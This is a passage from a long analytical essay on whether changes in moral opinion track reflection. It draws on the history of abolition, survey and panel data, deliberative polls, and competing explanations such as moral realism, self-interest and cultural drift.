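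Forced labour also returned in the twentieth century, in countries with schools, factories and long traditions of moral philosophy. By 1944, Germany was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom were forced to work. The Soviet Union sent millions of its own citizens to labour camps. These cases undermine the idea that industry makes forced labour obsolete, and show how quickly a government can bring it back when the victims have no power and nobody can safely object.

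But neither government openly restored the legal ownership of people, and Germany's system ended with its defeat. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Nearly all governments officially condemn forced labour, which gives victims and their allies a standard to appeal to that slaves in ancient Athens did not have. This condemnation can also encourage governments to hide the practice.

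### Consequences for the premises

Abolition is good evidence for the premise that some means of conflict are asymmetric. Escapes, slaves' own accounts of their lives and the results of emancipation all helped abolitionists more than defenders of slavery because of what slavery was like. Abolition supports the premise about overlap only if slaves count among the players. Better information would have removed several of large slaveholders' excuses but left them a strong reason to continue.

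We can't tell from abolition alone whether asymmetric means generally favour the better side. In this dispute the means that helped were on the winning side, but historians study abolition because it won. A fair test would include causes that failed despite having similar evidence and protest behind them, such as earlier slave revolts that nobody outside the colony heard about. It would also include successful movements that people would not endorse on reflection.

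As for accumulation, the legal bans have lasted, but many of the rights that came with them have not. The bans are also recent compared with the thousands of years of slavery before them, and much of their spread goes back to decisions in one country. Drescher's figures rule out the simplest economic explanation of British abolition, but national pride, religious revival and party politics remain possible causes alongside reflection. Appiah's theory, discussed in the New York Review of Books, is that a change in ideas of honour ended the slave trade and slavery. A Briton who opposed slavery because it disgraced the nation might have reached a conclusion he would also endorse on reflection. To show that reflection helped him reach it, a historian would need evidence that he would have cared less about the disgrace if the slaves had been as content as their owners claimed.

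## What surveys show about recent moral opinion

Pollsters have asked large samples of people the same moral questions for about half a century. Researchers have also given some people better information and recorded what they thought afterwards. For recent decades, we can therefore check whether moral opinion has moved in a consistent direction and, more roughly, whether better-informed people would have moved the same way.

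### A common direction and growing distances

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world since 1981. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), the political scientist Christian Welzel used its data from about 95 societies to study what he called emancipative values, which favour free choice and equal opportunities. He scored people from 0 to 1 on twelve questions, such as whether children should learn independence or obedience, whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified, and whether men make better political leaders than women. Average scores had risen in most societies with long survey records, and younger people scored higher than older people almost everywhere.

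Yet countries have also grown further apart on the same values. Surveys between 1981 and 2022 covered 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part more than once, and national averages diverged on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries (the standard deviation of their averages) grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. These increases are among the largest. For the typical value, the correlation between time and spread was only 0.28, and even on the values that diverged most, the spread has levelled off in the three latest survey rounds.

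Opinion in two places can move in the same direction and still end up further apart if it changes faster in one. Surveys asked people how justifiable homosexuality is. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

The common direction is far from universal, and some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between their first and latest surveys, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. On the values on which countries diverged most, average opinion became more emancipative in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

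Moral opinion in two countries can diverge for decades even if both are moving toward the same target. Suppose the countries start at 0.3 and 0.2, and people in both would want 0.8 on reflection. The first closes a fifth of its remaining distance each decade, and the second a twentieth. After fifty years they are at about 0.64 and 0.34, so the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.3. After four hundred years it has shrunk to 0.08. But two countries moving toward different targets could look the same for the first fifty years, so the roughly forty years of survey data may not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

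Neighbouring countries' values have meanwhile become more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35. If countries copy their neighbours, 76 countries provide far fewer than 76 independent tests of whether values tend to move in a particular direction. The eighth round of the World Values Survey is scheduled for 2024 to 2026, and its results should show whether the recent levelling off has lasted.

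### Changed minds and new generations

A country's average opinion can change because people change their minds, or because old people die and young people who think differently replace them. The difference matters to the forum claim because only the first kind of change shows that a reform's opponents could come to accept it. The first commenter in the forum exchange suspected that old moralities mostly end because the people who hold them die.

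Researchers can make a first estimate of how far individuals have changed their minds by following people born in the same years through successive surveys. If 45 per cent of those born in the 1950s approved of divorce in 1990 and 65 per cent did in 2010, many of them must have changed their minds. If approval stayed the same within every birth group while the national average rose, the rise came from younger people replacing older ones. Panel surveys give a more direct measure because they question the same individuals several times, but researchers still have to separate lasting change from careless answers and passing moods.

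Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did so with three interviews, each two years apart. Suppose a man opposes same-sex marriage in the first interview and supports it in the second. If he has really changed his mind, his second answer is the better guide to his third. If he merely wavered, the first two answers are equally good guides. The researchers therefore estimated

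E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. The weight on the second answer, φ, is 0.5 if people have settled views and only waver around them, and it rises toward 1 as lasting changes become more common.

They applied this to 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. For 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent, they found no evidence of lasting change. Most of the others showed very little. On whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of them had only been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less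 than 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of having really changed their minds.

Most views about race, gender and family seemed to be formed by age eighteen. On these subjects, the first commenter looks largely right that opinion changes mainly because new generations replace older ones. Later work on more than 500 questions from the same panels found even stronger evidence of settled views. Reflection could still contribute to such changes, for example through what young people notice for themselves, but few of the original opponents changed their minds.

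But the method may miss some change. It ignores any shift that moves everyone equally, and random errors in the answers make views look more settled than they are. Small changes can also add up. If 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, opinion would move 10 points in twenty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and argues that people can still change in adulthood, especially after major life transitions.

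### Same-sex relationships in the United States

People's views are usually settled, but American opinion on homosexuality is the main exception. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in individuals' views on all six of their questions about gay rights. Support for legal marijuana also grew considerably in those years, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones.

In 1988, about one American in ten agreed that gay couples should have the right to marry, according to General Social Survey figures in ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025). Gallup polls, which word the question differently, found 27 per cent support for legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022 (Gallup, *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, 2026).

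Generational replacement can't explain most of that rise. Suppose, generously, that young adults replace 2 per cent of the adult population each year, and that 80 per cent of them support same-sex marriage, compared with 50 per cent of those who die. Support would then grow by 0.6 points a year, which accounts for about 16 points of the 44-point rise between 1996 and 2022.

The sociologists Delia Baldassarri and Barum Park argued in *Was There a Culture War?* (2020) that Democrats and Republicans had both become more liberal on most moral issues since the 1970s, with Democrats moving faster. On economic questions and civil rights, they said, the parties had grown apart. Opinion on same-sex marriage fit their description until recently. Between 2004 and 2022, support rose 33 points in each party, from 54 to 87 per cent among Democrats and from 22 to 55 per cent among Republicans, according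 to Gallup figures in Lotz (2026), *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*.

One explanation for this unusual change is that straight people discovered that they already knew gay people. Victor Kumar, Aditi Kodipady and Liane Young proposed a version of this explanation in 2022. In Kumar and May's summary, sexual orientation is easier to hide than race, so people can come to like and admire someone before learning that the person is gay. Gay people also grow up in every kind of family and neighbourhood, while segregation keeps many white and black Americans apart. Both differences make it easier to reason from a gay friend or relative to gay people in general.

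The timing is consistent with the idea that knowing gay people made Americans more tolerant. In 1985, about a quarter of Americans said that a friend, relative or colleague had come out to them as gay, and by 2013 about three-quarters did. But gay people prefer to confide in those they expect to be tolerant, so tolerance may lead to contact rather than the other way around. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta reduced this problem by following the same people from 2006 to 2010. Support for same-sex marriage grew more among those who had a gay acquaintance in 2006 than among similar people who had none. This is good evidence that contact changed people's opinions, but weaker evidence that reasoning did.

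If contact does work this way, it is an asymmetric means, as slaves' escapes were. A man who believes that gay people are a danger to children learns something true when he finds out that his brother is gay, and opponents of gay rights can't arrange an equally common experience that teaches the opposite. But this advantage depends on gay people being part of voters' own families, which has nothing to do with how good their case is. Prisoners and foreigners may have equally good complaints, but voters are less likely to find out that a close relative belongs to either group.

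### The recent reversal

Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage has fallen since 2022. In May 2026, Gallup found it at 65 per cent, 6 points below its peak. Over the same period, the share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 to 62 per cent, mostly between 2022 and 2023. Acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026.

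A fall of 6 points is close to what chance could produce. The 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of 4 points, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026), so the margin for the difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. But other pollsters have found declines too. *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), from PRRI, an institute that studies religion and public opinion, reports that support for laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination fell from 80 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2026, slightly lower than in 2015, when PRRI first asked about it.

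Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that an Economist/YouGov poll of July 2026 put support at 54 per cent. This is much lower than Gallup's figure, partly because of how the pollsters record doubt. Opposition was 32 per cent in both polls, but 13 per cent of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while Gallup's figures leave only 3 per cent without an opinion.

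Republicans account for most of the fall in support for same-sex marriage. Their support dropped from 55 to 37 per cent in four years, while support fell 6 points among independents and did not change among Democrats. PRRI found that support for anti-discrimination laws fell almost as much among independents (13 points) as among Republicans (14 points). Part of the Republican change may come from people joining or leaving the party, since these polls don't track the same individuals over time, but that could not explain the fall in the whole population.

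Contact with gay people could not explain the decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage either, since Republicans still have gay relatives. Tony Perkins, who heads the conservative Family Research Council, thinks people learned from what followed legalisation. In his view, supporters of same-sex marriage promised that nothing else would change, and the public then saw explicit displays at pride parades, pressure on employees to affirm new identities, and medical transition for minors. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programmes. If Republicans were following their leaders, some of the earlier rise may have had the same cause, since several prominent Republicans had endorsed same-sex marriage in the years before it.

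Four years of decline are weak evidence about a pull that would take centuries to show, just as twenty-six years of rising support did not establish one. Support may also rise again as younger generations replace older ones. In May 2025, Gallup (2025) found that 76 per cent of adults under 35 considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, compared with 57 per cent of those aged 55 or over. But the reversal is evidence against the simple account that people thought about homosexuality, reached a conclusion and kept it.

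### A weekend of better information

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling to find out what people would think on reflection, by giving them better information without choosing their conclusions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers that advocates on each side have checked for balance, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small mixed groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end they answer the original survey questions again.

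This is fairly close to weak extrapolation. Participants get more facts and more time, but not so much that they become different people, and they say for themselves whether they accept the result. But a weekend is longer than the evening or two of conversation the definition allows, and being with other people is part of the treatment.

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Before the event, 79 per cent of Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States, and afterwards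 40 per cent did. Democrats' support for giving every child a government-funded savings bond at birth fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

These are very large changes for a weekend, and they went in both political directions. Participants seem to have grown more sympathetic to immigrants and more worried about the cost of new programmes. Later events have produced similar changes. At a 2023 event on elections and voting, Republican support for restoring the vote to people who had served sentences for serious crimes rose from about a third to well over half.

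When Bulgarians deliberated in 2007 about policy toward the Roma, who face severe discrimination there, the share of participants who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell by about half.

Critics object that the sample stops being random once some people refuse to come. Organisers can compare those who attend with those who decline, but they can't measure everything that makes a person willing to spend a weekend discussing immigration. Someone also has to choose which facts go in the briefing. And a Republican who has just eaten lunch with an immigrant may soften his answers out of politeness, then harden them again at home. Fishkin's team found that participants in the 2019 event voted differently from the control group a year later. This suggests that the weekend had some lasting effect, but it doesn't show that each new opinion survived.

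The make-up of the groups also matters. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of liberal Boulder talked only with each other, as did residents of conservative Colorado Springs. Discussion made the liberals more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues.

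These people had no settled wants about civil unions under the cautious rule, which counts only the conclusions people would reach in every reasonable order and setting. A defender of deliberative polls can reply that hearing only one's own side is not a reasonable setting, because it leaves out half the relevant considerations. This reply is persuasive, but it makes the result depend on a standard of balance that opponents would first have to accept.

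### Simulating an informed public

Researchers can estimate informed opinion more cheaply with statistical models. The political scientist Scott Althaus used surveys of American voters from the late 1980s and the 1990s that included both policy questions and tests of political knowledge. He estimated how opinion varied with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, race, income, education and so on. Then he calculated what the public would think if everyone held the opinions of the best-informed people who shared their characteristics.

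Suppose 40 per cent of poorly informed farmers and 60 per cent of well-informed farmers support a policy. If 70 per cent of farmers are poorly informed, an ordinary poll finds 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 per cent support. The simulation gives 60 per cent. Repeating this for every group and adding up the results produces an estimate for the whole country.

Simulated informed opinion differed from actual opinion by about 7 percentage points on average, and in a minority of cases the majority changed sides. The simulated public was more liberal on social questions such as abortion and gay rights. On economic questions it was often more conservative, with more trust in markets and less enthusiasm for government programmes.

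Larry Bartels, another political scientist, had applied a similar method to six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He estimated that incumbents did almost 5 points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have if every voter had been fully informed. The estimated changes in individual votes were larger than these totals because many of them cancelled out. The differences that remained are evidence against Scott Alexander's hope that the errors of many people cancel out.

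The models may be wrong to assume that a poorly informed farmer who learned more would come to think like a well-informed one. People who follow politics may also differ from their neighbours in personality, intelligence or whom they talk to, and any of these could affect their views. In addition, most knowledge tests cover facts such as which party controls Congress or who the chief justice is, and not knowing these facts isn't why anyone opposes gay rights.

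Informed people also hear more from politicians, journalists and academics. If those groups are socially liberal, their audience may pick up liberal opinions along with the facts. The simulation would then estimate what the public would think if everyone heard more of an elite's views, which is a poor guide to what people would want on reflection.

Experiments that give people a particular fact avoid some of these difficulties. In 2001, the political scientist Martin Gilens told some Americans that foreign aid took up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. They were much less likely than others to want it cut. Even people who knew a lot about politics in general changed their answers. This is like Harold learning that caning does not keep order.

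### Comparing the two directions

In Althaus's simulation of a better-informed public in the 1990s, support for gay rights was higher than among the real public, whose support then rose sharply over the next quarter of a century. The simulation matched the direction of later opinion, although many people also expected the change for other reasons, such as young people's attitudes.

Other issues fit less well. The simulated public was also more favourable to legal abortion, yet American opinion on abortion has moved little in the three decades since. On immigration, the fit depends on which years are compared. The 2019 event made participants more welcoming, but the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28 per cent in 2020 to 55 per cent in 2024, then fell to 30 per cent in 2025. Neither swing resembles slow movement toward a considered view.

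British opinion on punishment allows a test over a longer period. At the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend learning about and discussing crime. The share who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent, but most participants still favoured the death penalty afterwards. Twenty years later, support for the death penalty in Britain had fallen to just under half, from about three-quarters in the 1980s. If the public was moving toward a better-informed view, the participants had not reached it after their weekend of discussion.

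Ireland seems to offer a better match. In 2013, a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens and 33 politicians heard evidence on same-sex marriage, and 79 per cent voted to allow it. Two years later, the country approved it in a referendum, with 62 per cent in favour. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, and 64 per cent wanted it available early in pregnancy without the woman giving a reason. Polls suggested the public would not go nearly that far, but in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban, knowing that the government planned to allow abortion on those terms.

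Both Irish bodies helped bring about the votes they seemed to predict. Governments called the referendums partly because of the bodies' recommendations, which campaigners also quoted. Polls had already shown majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met. The cases show that deliberation can influence a country, as the causal thesis requires, but they can't show that the country would have moved that way without it.

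Nobody appears to have tested systematically whether informed opinion predicts later opinion, though the data for a first attempt already exist. Researchers could take every moral question in American surveys from the 1980s and 1990s and estimate, using only data from that time, how far informed opinion differed from actual opinion. They could then check whether opinion moved toward the informed position over the next twenty years, and whether it moved further where the difference was larger. Someone who did not know the later results should select the questions.

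Such a study would need to cover many issues. Suppose the differences between informed and actual opinion vary by about 7 points from issue to issue, and opinion shifts by about 10 points over twenty years for unrelated reasons. If opinion also closed a fifth of each difference, 100 independent issues would give an estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 10/(7 × √100), or 0.14, too uncertain to rule out chance. With 200 issues the standard error falls to 0.10, which is just about enough. Opinions on moral issues tend to move together, so the study would need more than 200.

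The study would also have to separate the effect of information from the effect of influence. Educated people run newspapers, schools and parliaments, so the public may drift toward their opinions whether or not those opinions are better informed. Deliberative polls with control groups would help, because organisers would choose at random who received the information. More than a hundred deliberative polls have been held since 1994, many in countries where later surveys could measure the outcome. Researchers would need to allow for trends already under way, the age gap on each issue, and the advantage some positions have in widely shared arguments, which Strimling and colleagues measure.

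Even a clear result would show only the combined effect of everything that moves opinion. Premise 4 is about the net direction of asymmetric means. If it is right, opinion should also move toward the informed position faster where people can publish and organise freely than where a government stops them, and faster on issues where those affected can speak for themselves. If censorship made no difference to the speed, something other than argument and protest would probably be moving opinion.

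## Other explanations of the same history

Scholars have proposed several causes other than argument and protest for changes in moral opinion. Some of these explanations would keep the claim that societies have moved toward what people would want on reflection and change only the cause. Others would make the movement an accidental result of wealth, fashion or schooling.

### Moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that values have moved in one direction because people have been discovering moral facts. He is a moral realist, so he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. The facts he has in mind are broadly liberal: that people are moral equals, that every individual deserves respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong.

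Huemer surveys the decline of war, torture, slavery, dictatorship and empire, and cites a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He doesn't think chance could have produced this pattern, because changes on many separate issues fit a single outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Explaining each change separately would require too many coincidences. The Civil War may explain why slavery ended in the United States, but not why it also became illegal everywhere else while women gained the vote and people stopped seeing conquest as glorious. Genes can't explain the changes either. American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think segregationists had been having fewer children than their opponents.

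Huemer expects moral knowledge to grow much as knowledge of nature does. Early societies had many different beliefs about how the Earth formed, while astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree. In ethics, a few people in every generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice some of their society's errors but not all, because it is hard to think far beyond one's own culture. John Locke wanted the state to tolerate other religions but not atheists, whose oaths he considered worthless. Once a society had accepted Locke's position, people could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too. Huemer thinks such reformers often succeed because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

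On this account, the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable, given that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that people tend to abolish what they consider unjust. The injustice did not itself cause anyone to act. The explanation therefore depends almost entirely on whether moral beliefs do become more accurate.

Huemer's small steps closely resemble weak extrapolation, but his reformers move toward the moral facts, whereas the forum commenter thought conflict moves its participants toward what they would accept. Suppose it is a moral fact that eating animals is wrong, but most people would go on eating them however long they thought about it. Huemer would expect vegetarianism to spread eventually, and the forum commenter would not. Historians can't use this difference to choose between the two views without first knowing which moral claims are true.

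Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, disputes that there was a string of coincidences. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and countries influenced one another through example, negotiation and force. Almost every country came to endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, but they did so through the United Nations after a world war, not by discovering human rights independently. Industrial societies also face similar problems, so they often find similar solutions. Hopster adds that if moral discovery resembled mathematics, small groups of experts should have led it, but most of the people who led it were demanding better treatment for themselves.

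Reasoning could have contributed to these changes even if there are no independent moral facts to discover. Hopster thinks people often change their views because they want to treat like cases alike, and the lessons of history influence which cases they compare. For example, Europeans who had lived under Nazi rule had a strong reason to compare their own country's racial laws with Germany's.

The importance of circumstances is awkward for Huemer's moral realism. Suppose, as Hopster thinks, that abolition had to wait until wage labour offered an alternative to slavery. If wage labour is unrelated to the moral facts, people arrived at the truth when they did by luck, so they didn't know it. If the two are related, Huemer has to explain how, since he accepts that moral facts cause nothing. He replies that mathematical facts cause nothing either, yet people know them. That may show that moral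 knowledge is possible, but it doesn't explain why a change in the labour market would improve it.

### Self-interest and empathy

*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) explains the liberal trend without appealing to moral facts. Our distant ancestors probably lived like chimpanzees, under a dominant male. At some point, hunter-gatherers banded together against such bullies, and anthropologists have never recorded a group of nomadic foragers that lets one man give orders to another. Farming then supported larger populations, which needed leaders and could field armies, and these hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. On this account, the recent spread of liberal values is partly a return to the equality of hunter-gatherers.

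Most people dislike being at the bottom of a hierarchy, so those who are there push for better treatment whenever they can. Their success inspires other groups to do the same. As societies become richer and better policed, people see less violence, grow more sensitive to it and feel empathy for more of their fellow citizens. Cofnas thinks natural selection explains why people have empathy at all, so moral beliefs based on it are not evidence of independent moral facts.

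Cofnas finds further support in what reformers overlook. American colonists fought for liberty while keeping slaves. He asks why, if they were perceiving a moral truth, they did not see that it applied to their slaves. He also points out that people have become much more liberal toward fellow citizens than toward foreigners. In a 2017 survey, 57 per cent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6 per cent thought it spent too little, although aid took up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. Some of the 57 per cent would probably have changed their minds on learning the true figure, as people did in Gilens's experiment. But no mainstream politician anywhere proposes to share a country's wealth with the whole world according to need.

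The strength of Huemer's argument depends on how surprising the liberal trend would be if there were no moral facts. Suppose someone thinks realism has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and that a worldwide liberal trend would be 80 per cent likely if it were true. If the trend would be only 10 per cent likely without moral facts, observing it should raise their confidence in realism to 77 per cent. If self-interest and empathy would make the trend 70 per cent likely even without moral facts, their confidence should rise only to 33 per cent.

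Cofnas's explanation weakens the forum claim much less than it weakens Huemer's. People who resist an arrangement because it treats them badly are using one of the asymmetric means that Railton described, whether or not they perceive a moral truth. But a slave's self-interest explains only what the slave wanted. It doesn't show that the master would have accepted abolition on reflection, which the forum claim requires.

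Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, suggests a way to include the master. He agrees that Cofnas has defeated the argument for moral facts that are independent of what people want. But some philosophers think moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their aims, and Arvan thinks Cofnas's history supports this kind of realism. The oppressed benefit from more liberal rules, and because they tend to revolt in the long run, their oppressors eventually benefit from such rules too. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that rational people who must compete for scarce goods should accept fair terms of cooperation, since others will not freely accept anything else.

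Arvan argues that an uncertain future makes fairness prudent. The obvious counterexample is a planter who owned slaves for forty years and died rich in 1850. Arvan admits that kings, tyrants and slaveholders may profit from illiberal systems for their whole lives, and that this raises a question about whether moral rules apply to everyone. "The long run" can last several generations, and a selfish man has no reason to care what happens to his great-grandchildren. If Arvan is right, elites who might soon lose their position should accept fair rules earlier than secure ones do. That would fit the British reforms of 1832 and 1867, although a frightened elite may just be conceding as little as it can.

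### Values that pay

The forum essay *Value evolution*, by Phil Goetz, treats moral change as a kind of natural selection in which values spread when they benefit people in power, and reflection plays little part. Goetz suggests that Christianity helped the later Roman Empire survive by teaching slaves to obey their masters, so that fewer soldiers were needed to keep order. In his account, societies stopped admiring fighters when modern weapons made war too expensive and crowded cities made brawling dangerous.

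He also denies that anyone could have evidence of moral improvement. He challenges readers to describe a history in which a whole society believed for a century that its ancestors' values were better than its own, without returning to them. One reader mentioned the ancient Greek belief in decline from a golden age. Another replied that people with such beliefs usually thought their ancestors had behaved better by the same standards, not that they had held better ones.

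This is a good argument against judging the past by present opinion, but it doesn't apply to every standard. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) replies that anyone with a plausible moral criterion, and good evidence that a change met it, can judge whether the change was progress. The reflective standard can also show that a change was not progress. If a town banned inoculation because of a false rumour, its norms would have moved away from what its people would want on reflection, and a historian could find that out from letters and parish records.

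Goetz's readers also criticized his history. The Roman Empire had almost stopped expanding two centuries before its officials tolerated Christianity, and ancient cities were full of young men long before people stopped admiring fighters. Another reader cited Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a moral change that did not obviously enrich the powerful. But it lasted only from 1920 to 1933, and a defender of Goetz could say that disadvantageous values appear all the time and soon disappear. People might then propose new norms for moral reasons, but which norms survived would depend on the advantages they brought.

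On that version of the theory, a moral change that puts a society at a disadvantage for generations would be strong evidence against selection by advantage. Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade may be an example. Proponents also have to specify who benefits. A norm that makes everyone in a society better off is likely to be one they would endorse on reflection, so the two explanations make the same prediction. Their predictions differ when a norm helps rulers but harms everyone else, as in Goetz's own example of telling slaves to obey.

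### Safety and plenty

Buchanan and Powell think people become more inclusive when life is safe and prosperous. In their 2016 theory, as Cofnas summarises it, humans evolved two responses to outsiders. Strangers could bring disease, compete for food, attack the group or weaken its unity, but they could also bring trade and marriage partners. People who see signs of danger adopt a morality that favours their own group, and people who see few such signs extend moral concern more widely.

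This explanation fits some changes better than others. Cofnas objects that men kept women down because they had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they thought women were dangerous strangers who carried disease. But Buchanan and Powell point out that people have become more concerned about animals, which can't organise or threaten anyone. This is hard to explain if moral change comes entirely from groups fighting for themselves.

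Huemer doubts that prosperity makes people liberal, because the richest and safest people of the past were aristocrats who oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell could reply that aristocrats were not very safe, since they might fear plague, rival families and peasant revolts.

The forum claim is doubtful if better conditions change people's values without reflection. In that case, moral concern should rise and fall with conditions. A long epidemic or depression would make people as hostile to outsiders as their great-grandparents were, and about as quickly as good times had made them kinder. If good conditions mainly allow people to think and to meet outsiders, people should keep most of their earlier conclusions when times get harder, although they may stop reaching new ones. The Depression of the 1930s doesn't settle the matter, because it helped bring a violently racist government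 to power in Germany but not in Sweden or the United States.

Safety may also be part of what it means to reflect well. A frightened villager who believes every stranger carries plague is making a factual mistake, and he may lose the belief after a few healthy strangers pass through. Good conditions would then correct errors as a well-run debate does. But safety can also mislead people if it makes them forget dangers that are still real. *The dynamics of moral progress*, a paper that uses abolition as its example, treats changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions as the main driver of progress, but as deeply intertwined with changes in belief.

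A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) suggested that richer and happier people have more time and energy to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that thinking about ethics competes with other uses of leisure. The post summarises Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year. That is roughly 6 per cent of what their combined wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Leisure evidently doesn't turn most people into philanthropists, though a society might need only a few people who use it to think about ethics.

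### Drift, and a circle that also narrows

Goetz thought values follow advantage. Robin Hanson, who earlier attributed many changes in values to wealth, has argued in recent essays that values used to follow advantage but no longer do. For most of history, thousands of small peasant cultures lived close to starvation. Those with harmful customs died out or copied their neighbours, so customs could improve even if nobody understood them, as with the preparation of manioc. Those cultures have since merged into nations and, among educated people, into something close to a single world culture. Peace and wealth let a society keep harmful norms for generations before it suffers much, while activists change its norms faster than before. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

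Competition still improves things that vary within a society, such as business methods, because badly run firms go bankrupt. But selection can't easily improve a norm that everybody shares. Hanson's main evidence is that birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep the population from shrinking.

This kind of drift need not look random. If educated people around the world follow the same fashions, their values will change together on many issues and may keep moving in the same direction for a long time. Drift could therefore produce the features that Huemer considered incompatible with chance.

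The best reply to Hanson is that norms can be bad for a culture's survival but good for the people who live under them. A woman in 1900 who wanted two children and had eight would not have seen her great-granddaughter's freedom as decay. But people in many rich countries have fewer children than they tell pollsters they would like, so the decline can't all be what they want. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible across all lives, might also regret the decline because fewer people have been born. Forethought points out that the United States would have more than a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

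Hanson expects selection to return eventually, through religious communities that have many children, most of whom stay. The Amish in North America number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, they would number about 410 million in two centuries, more than the present population of the United States. Their values would then have prevailed through population growth, whether or not people today would endorse them on reflection.

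In *The Narrowing Circle*, the writer Gwern Branwen questions whether the circle of moral concern has widened, a popular sign that moral change has a direction. He argues that people who claim it has widened count the groups that have entered the circle and overlook those that have left. People used to devote enormous care and expense to gods and ancestors. He says fetuses, prisoners and graves also receive less moral regard than they once did.

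One of Yudkowsky's commenters replied that gods do not exist, but that reply doesn't work for prisoners and fetuses. People who disagree about abortion often know the same biology and disagree about whether a fetus has moral standing, so nobody can call removing fetuses from the moral circle a gain or a loss without taking a side. The treatment of prisoners has changed in both directions. Most countries have stopped flogging them, but the United States locks up a far larger share of its people than it did in 1970.

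A fair count would include the groups that left the circle of moral concern as well as those that entered it. For each group, historians would ask whether people changed their minds because they learned something or because ignoring the group had become convenient. A scholar drawing up the list in 1500 would probably have put duties to God and the dead near the top and might not have thought to include animals.

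### Agreement that power has taught

In 1890, under intense federal pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought uses this example to show how pressure can first change what people say and later what they believe. The forum commenter describes a similar process, in which a vanguard wins and then teaches everyone's children. If moral change usually works this way, later generations will agree with whichever side won, and their agreement is no evidence that the losing side would have come to accept the change.

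Huemer accepts that most people today would have approved of slavery if they had grown up in the American South two centuries ago. But he replies that a belief learned from one's culture can still be knowledge if the people it came from reached it by a reliable method. People learn the age of the Earth from their culture without checking it, for example, and still know it because scientists used such a method.

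The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for beliefs that support somebody's power. People's acceptance of a justification for power does not support that justification if the power itself produced the acceptance. To apply the test, we ask whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A belief is suspect when those who teach it benefit from it and their power keeps people from seeing its faults. Learning a belief from someone powerful isn't enough to discredit it, since children learn to multiply from adults who have power over them.

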